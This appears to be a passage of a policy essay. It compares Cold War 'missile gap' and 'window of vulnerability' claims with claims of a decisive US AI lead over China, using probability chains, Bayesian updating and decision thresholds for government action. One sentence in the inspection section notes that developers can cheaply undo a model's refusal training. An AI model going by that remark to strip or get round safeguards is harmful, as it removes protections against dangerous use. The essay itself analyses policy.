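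In 1976 the director of central intelligence, George H. W. Bush, approved an experiment in which outside experts, known as Team B, reviewed the evidence behind official estimates. The team's mandate, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), was to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than those estimates held. A team with that task will usually find such a case, even if there is a better one for the opposite view. A Senate committee's report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, accepted that outside review was legitimate and that the experiment had produced some valid technical criticisms, but found that the team on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion.

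The fullest official answer came in April 1983 from the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), often called the Scowcroft Commission after its chairman, Brent Scowcroft. Its report compares the two arsenals:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM warheads | About 2,150 | Over 5,000 |
| Warheads on submarine missiles | About 5,000 | Almost 2,000 |
| Long-range bombers | About 330 | About 150 |

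The commission accepted that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of America's 1,047 ICBM silos with only part of its own ICBM force. But those silos held only 30 per cent of America's missile warheads. If half the American submarines had been at sea, about 2,500 warheads would have been out of reach.

American bombers also made the attack hard to time. Soviet submarines could hit the bomber bases within minutes, while Soviet ICBMs needed much longer to reach the silos. If the Soviet Union timed all its warheads to arrive together, it would have to launch the ICBMs first, and the bombers could take off once the launch was detected. If it launched everything at once, the bomber bases would be hit more than 15 minutes before the silos, and the United States could fire its ICBMs in the meantime. The commission therefore wanted American forces "assessed collectively and not in isolation".

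The commission recommended putting the new MX missile in existing silos, which makes little sense for anyone who thinks vulnerable silos leave the country defenceless. Ronald Reagan endorsed the plan that month, with 100 missiles, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The commission still thought the imbalance was dangerous, because Soviet leaders might try to exploit it in a crisis. It wanted the MX partly to correct the imbalance and partly to encourage the Soviet Union to negotiate.

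The claim about the silos also depended heavily on an uncertain measurement. The chance that one warhead destroys a silo is roughly

P = 1 − 0.5^((r / a)²)

where r is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and a is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. Suppose r is 300 metres and the attacker aims two perfectly reliable warheads at each of the 1,047 silos. If a is 200 metres, about 46 silos survive. If a is 300 metres, about 260 survive, and if it is 400 metres, about 480 do.

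American intelligence agencies lowered their estimate of the SS-19's accuracy in 1985. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig used Soviet records to argue that the missiles had been less accurate than American analysts had believed. Those corrections cast doubt on the Soviet advantage, but in 1983 the commission had already rejected the claim that the advantage was decisive, even while accepting the higher accuracy.

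### Multiplying the three links

Before anyone can put a number on an AI window, the claim has to be specific. Take the claim that by the end of 2029 the United States will have an AI lead over China that is real, durable and decisive. Suppose an analyst gives the first link a probability of 0.8, the second 0.5 if the first holds, and the third 0.2 if both earlier links hold. The probability of the whole claim is then

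0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08

or 8 per cent. The weakest link has the most room to change the result. Raising the first link to certainty would bring the total to only 10 per cent, while raising the last from 0.2 to 0.4 would double it to 16.

A single figure doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. If the analyst would accept anything from 0.7 to 0.9 for the first link, 0.3 to 0.7 for the second and 0.05 to 0.4 for the third, the combined probability could be anywhere from 1 to 25 per cent.

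The links also depend on each other, because a lead that keeps growing is more likely to become decisive than one that only persists. Suppose the 0.5 for durability consists of a 0.4 chance of an ordinary lasting lead and a 0.1 chance of one that compounds through AI research. If an ordinary lead has a 0.1 chance of proving decisive and a compounding one has a 0.6 chance, the average for the third link is still 0.2 and the total is still 8 per cent. But three-fifths of that 8 per cent comes from the compounding lead, although the analyst thinks such a lead is unlikely. Evidence about compounding would then be the most useful evidence the analyst could collect.

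### Updating on new evidence

A second method starts with a rough probability, expressed as odds, and adjusts it for each observation:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of each observation

The table starts from a probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. The probabilities in it are illustrative.

| Observation | Chance if the window is genuine | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
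|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 10% |
| America's advantage in compute is growing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 18% |
| Chinese models stay only months behind | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10% |
| A leading American company expects AI to double its pace of progress | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 18% |
| AI has brought little military or economic dominance so far | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 6% |

The four ratios multiply to 0.6. Odds of 1 to 9 become 0.6 to 9, which is a probability of about 6 per cent.

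An analyst who thinks dominance would arrive suddenly might treat its absence today as no evidence either way. The last ratio would then be 1 instead of 0.3, raising the answer to 18 per cent. Another who thinks a genuine window would already have left clear traces might use 0.1, lowering the answer to about 2 per cent. Two analysts can therefore agree on every fact and still differ ninefold because they disagree about one ratio. If they write the ratios down, they can at least see where they disagree.

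The starting probability matters as much as the evidence. Given the same evidence, someone who first put the chance that the window is genuine at 1 per cent would end at 0.6 per cent, and someone who began at 30 per cent would end at 20. The two Cold War cases don't justify starting at zero, since they are well known partly because the claims failed. Soviet leaders in the 1950s, by contrast, would have been right to fear a disarming American strike.

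Multiplying is correct only if each observation adds new information. METR's study of Anthropic and Anthropic's own announcement that it had met its threshold both rely largely on the company's internal data. If an analyst gave each a ratio of 2, the 6 per cent would become 12. But someone who has read one should hardly be surprised by the other, so the second might deserve a ratio of only 1.1, which gives 7 per cent. To check for overlap, an analyst can ask how much more likely the second observation is if the claim is true than if it is false, given the first.

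The same mistake can make a rival look weaker than it is. Five evaluations of one disappointing Chinese model provide a lot of evidence about that model but much less about China. It is also a mistake to combine the 8 per cent from the first method with the 6 per cent from the second as if they were independent findings. Both depend on the same evidence and the same person's judgement, so their agreement shows only that the person has been fairly consistent.

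### How sure a government must be before it acts

A probability of 6 or 8 per cent could justify some responses and rule out others. In the simplest case, acting makes sense if

probability that the window is genuine > cost of acting / loss avoided

The loss avoided is how much the action would save if the window were genuine. The rows on attack reuse the earlier example of a state that would lose 50 by waiting and 30 by going to war. The costs and benefits of the other steps are invented.

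| Step | Cost | Loss avoided | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch networks, disperse data centres and improve monitoring | 0.2 | 5 | 4% |
| Divert a large part of the budget to catching up | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Attack, if success is certain | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| Attack with an even chance of success | 30 | 25 | 120% |

If the probability that the window is genuine is 6 to 8 per cent, only the first step is worthwhile. The last step would not be justified even if the window were certainly genuine, because its downsides would outweigh its benefits.

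People who favour drastic action often reply that being at a rival's mercy is far worse than estimated here. If the loss avoided were 1,000 instead of 50, an attack that was certain to work would need a probability of only 3 per cent. But the attack could also do far more harm than estimated, by starting a nuclear war. If that war would be half as bad as being at a rival's mercy, the threshold for the attack is 50 per cent, and if it would be equally bad, 100 per cent. An argument that raises the estimate of the loss avoided but still counts only the harm of a conventional war is circular.

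A government can stop dispersing its data centres if better evidence arrives, but it can't take back an attack, so it should also count losing the chance to learn more as a reason against attacking. An attack based on the estimate of early 1960 would have relied on a figure about ten times too high, less than two years before it was corrected.

The risks of covert sabotage include the rival's response, even if the act itself looks easy and reversible. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the American and Chinese choices as a game. Both countries' economies grow most if they cooperate, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the model less stable, while adding shared dangers, such as misuse of AI, can create conditions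 for cooperation. The results depend on the payoffs Root chose, but they show how two governments could each take a step that passes the test and both end up worse off.

Defensive steps can also alarm a rival. Sending more missile submarines to sea protects a country's ability to retaliate, but it can look like preparation for war. Fixing weaknesses in civilian networks is much harder to misread.

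### Secrecy, bluff and institutional interest

In 1960 secrecy made the Soviet force look larger than it was, because analysts filled the gaps with calculations of what the Soviet Union might need. AI is at least as easy to hide, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what model is running inside or how good it is. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, which would leave no obvious moment to attack. Each side might then watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

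As Mazarr accepts, that argument is weaker if progress is sudden, because a single dramatic threshold could confront a government with the prospect of strategic defeat. Even then, the government would have to recognise the threshold in time, and the Cold War record doesn't suggest this would be easy.

Bluffing distorts the evidence too. According to the 1961 estimate, Soviet propaganda had carefully cultivated an image of great ICBM strength. If a state would boast eight times in ten with a large force and seven times in ten without one, the likelihood ratio of a boast is only about 1.1, so a boast is weak evidence of a large force. Boasting can also backfire. Fear of a missile gap helped to justify an American build-up that soon left the Soviet Union much further behind.

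An institution's interests can distort evidence even when nobody lies, because the institution decides which questions to ask and whom to put on a panel. *How We Got Oversold on Overkill* (Cahn, 1993), by a former arms-control official, describes a three-year study by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. The study concluded that military officials in the 1980s had exaggerated both the Soviet threat and America's vulnerability to it, and had misinformed Congress. Interests can also lead institutions to hide evidence, as when a Chinese company that depends on restricted chips has a reason to conceal how it trained its models.

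Reports that go against a source's interest deserve more weight. By September 1961 the Air Force had cut its estimate for that year from 200 to about 50, though this was still the highest of any agency. It is unlikely to have done so without strong evidence. For the same reason, a Chinese laboratory's admission that it is falling behind is better evidence of an American lead than an American laboratory's claim to be ahead.

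Disagreement is useful if someone writes it down. The Cold War estimates recorded each agency's dissenting numbers in footnotes, so readers can now see that the Army and Navy's were the most accurate in August 1960. A government could ask several teams with different views to make numerical forecasts about AI. If it asks one team to make the best case that a window exists, it should ask another to make the best case that none does.

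### Why beliefs about moving first matter

RAND has tested how people might use such evidence in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which people advised an imaginary American president. Participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

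Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage argued for a more aggressive response, even though this meant cutting short the government's normal procedures. Their view of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Participants who worried more about AI safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

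Six runs are a small sample, and the participants faced no consequences for their advice. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since people who already favour confrontation may be quicker to see a first-mover advantage. But the participants themselves wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage would last. Their advice depended on the second and third links, for which the evidence is weakest.

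A separate RAND model of the race assumes that the decision to accelerate depends on the perceived benefit of being first and the perceived risks, so its results can't confirm what the exercise suggested. The model can still show how a mistaken belief would affect a decision. Suppose a government needs a probability of 20 per cent before it starts a crash programme. With the other links at 0.8 and 0.5, it would start one if it put the third link at 0.5 or more, but would hold back at 0.4. A modest change in an estimate that nobody can check could therefore set off a race.

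### Deciding in advance what would change the assessment

People who expect a window can usually interpret whatever happens next as support for it. They can take a rival falling behind as a sign that the danger is growing, or a rival catching up as a sign that it is more urgent. An analyst can prevent this by writing down, before the results arrive, what each one would mean. The table starts from the 6 per cent reached above, and its probabilities are again illustrative.

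| Observation by the end of 2027 | Chance if the window is genuine | Chance if it is not | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's lag on unpublished tests exceeds 18 months | 0.5 | 0.1 | 25% |
| The lag is 18 months or less | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4% |
| China suddenly keeps many more missile submarines at sea, with no other crisis to explain it | 0.5 | 0.05 | 40% |
| Officials warn publicly of a dangerous gap | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7% |

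The first two rows depend on each other, because if a long lag would raise the probability to 25 per cent, the absence of one has to lower it, here to about 4 per cent. An analyst who would raise the estimate in the first case but leave it unchanged in the second isn't using the lag as evidence. The fall is smaller than the rise because a long lag is the less likely result.

Each entry needs a date, a measure and someone other than the analyst to check it. "China falls far behind" is too vague, because both sides could claim to have been right. The plan should also link results to decisions. With the thresholds above, a rise from 6 to 25 per cent would justify the large catch-up programme but fall far short of justifying an attack. Collecting more evidence wastes effort if no plausible result would change what the government does.

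Plans also need to allow for unexpected evidence. In 1957 nobody could have listed Corona's photographs as a future test, because the satellite had not yet flown. When such evidence arrives, the analyst can still estimate how probable it would be if the window were genuine and if it were not, before calculating how those estimates change the total. Working in this order makes it harder to choose numbers that give a welcome answer.

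### Inspection and restraint as sources of evidence

Governments can also get better evidence through inspections. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival has a secret data centre for training advanced models. Inspectors would find it 70 per cent of the time if it existed, and would raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time if it didn't. If they find nothing, the probability falls to about 7 per cent. A second inspection adds little if it would miss the same hiding place.

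Patell and Guest explain why inspection would be harder for AI than this example implies. To be sure that the United States couldn't use AI to destroy another state's sovereignty, the rival would have to know that every advanced system it had heard of was harmless, and that no others existed. Ruling out other systems might require tracking large amounts of compute across the country. Inspectors might also learn methods that the host wants to keep secret. And a developer can cheaply undo much of the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, so a model that passes one inspection may be different a week later.

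Restraint provides evidence about intentions. Patell and Guest use the word for a strategy in which the United States would show that it wouldn't threaten a rival's survival even if AI made this easy. A state gives up nothing by promising restraint, so an aggressive state would promise it as readily as a peaceful one, and the promise's likelihood ratio is close to 1. Spending money to show good intentions has the same weakness, because an aggressive state would also spend it if this gave it time to secure a decisive advantage.

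A signal is informative only if an aggressive state would lose more by sending it than a peaceful one would. One proposal is to house a large number of American AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. Americans could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But a state with a decisive advantage might consider the chips a small loss, or take them back by force. Intentions can also change with a new government, or with the experience of having so much power. Even well-meant measures can alarm a rival. New rules for weapons developed with AI, for example, might suggest that such weapons are close.

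These limits matter less if the rival is already uncertain. According to Patell and Guest, it may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. If it gives these beliefs probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, each conditional on the ones before, it puts the chance of being destroyed at 9 per cent. Restraint that halved the last probability would cut the total to 4.5 per cent, even without proving what the United States intends. Mazarr suggests that both countries start by formally committing not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that promises won't be enough when the two countries trust each other so little, but thinks they could be a basis for further measures.

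Inspection can also change what it measures. The Scowcroft Commission pointed out that arms-control agreements had limited missile launchers partly because satellites could count them, and that this encouraged both sides to build large missiles with many warheads. An agreement that counted large data centres could similarly encourage developers to spread training across many small ones. The count would then fall while the capability it was meant to measure kept growing.
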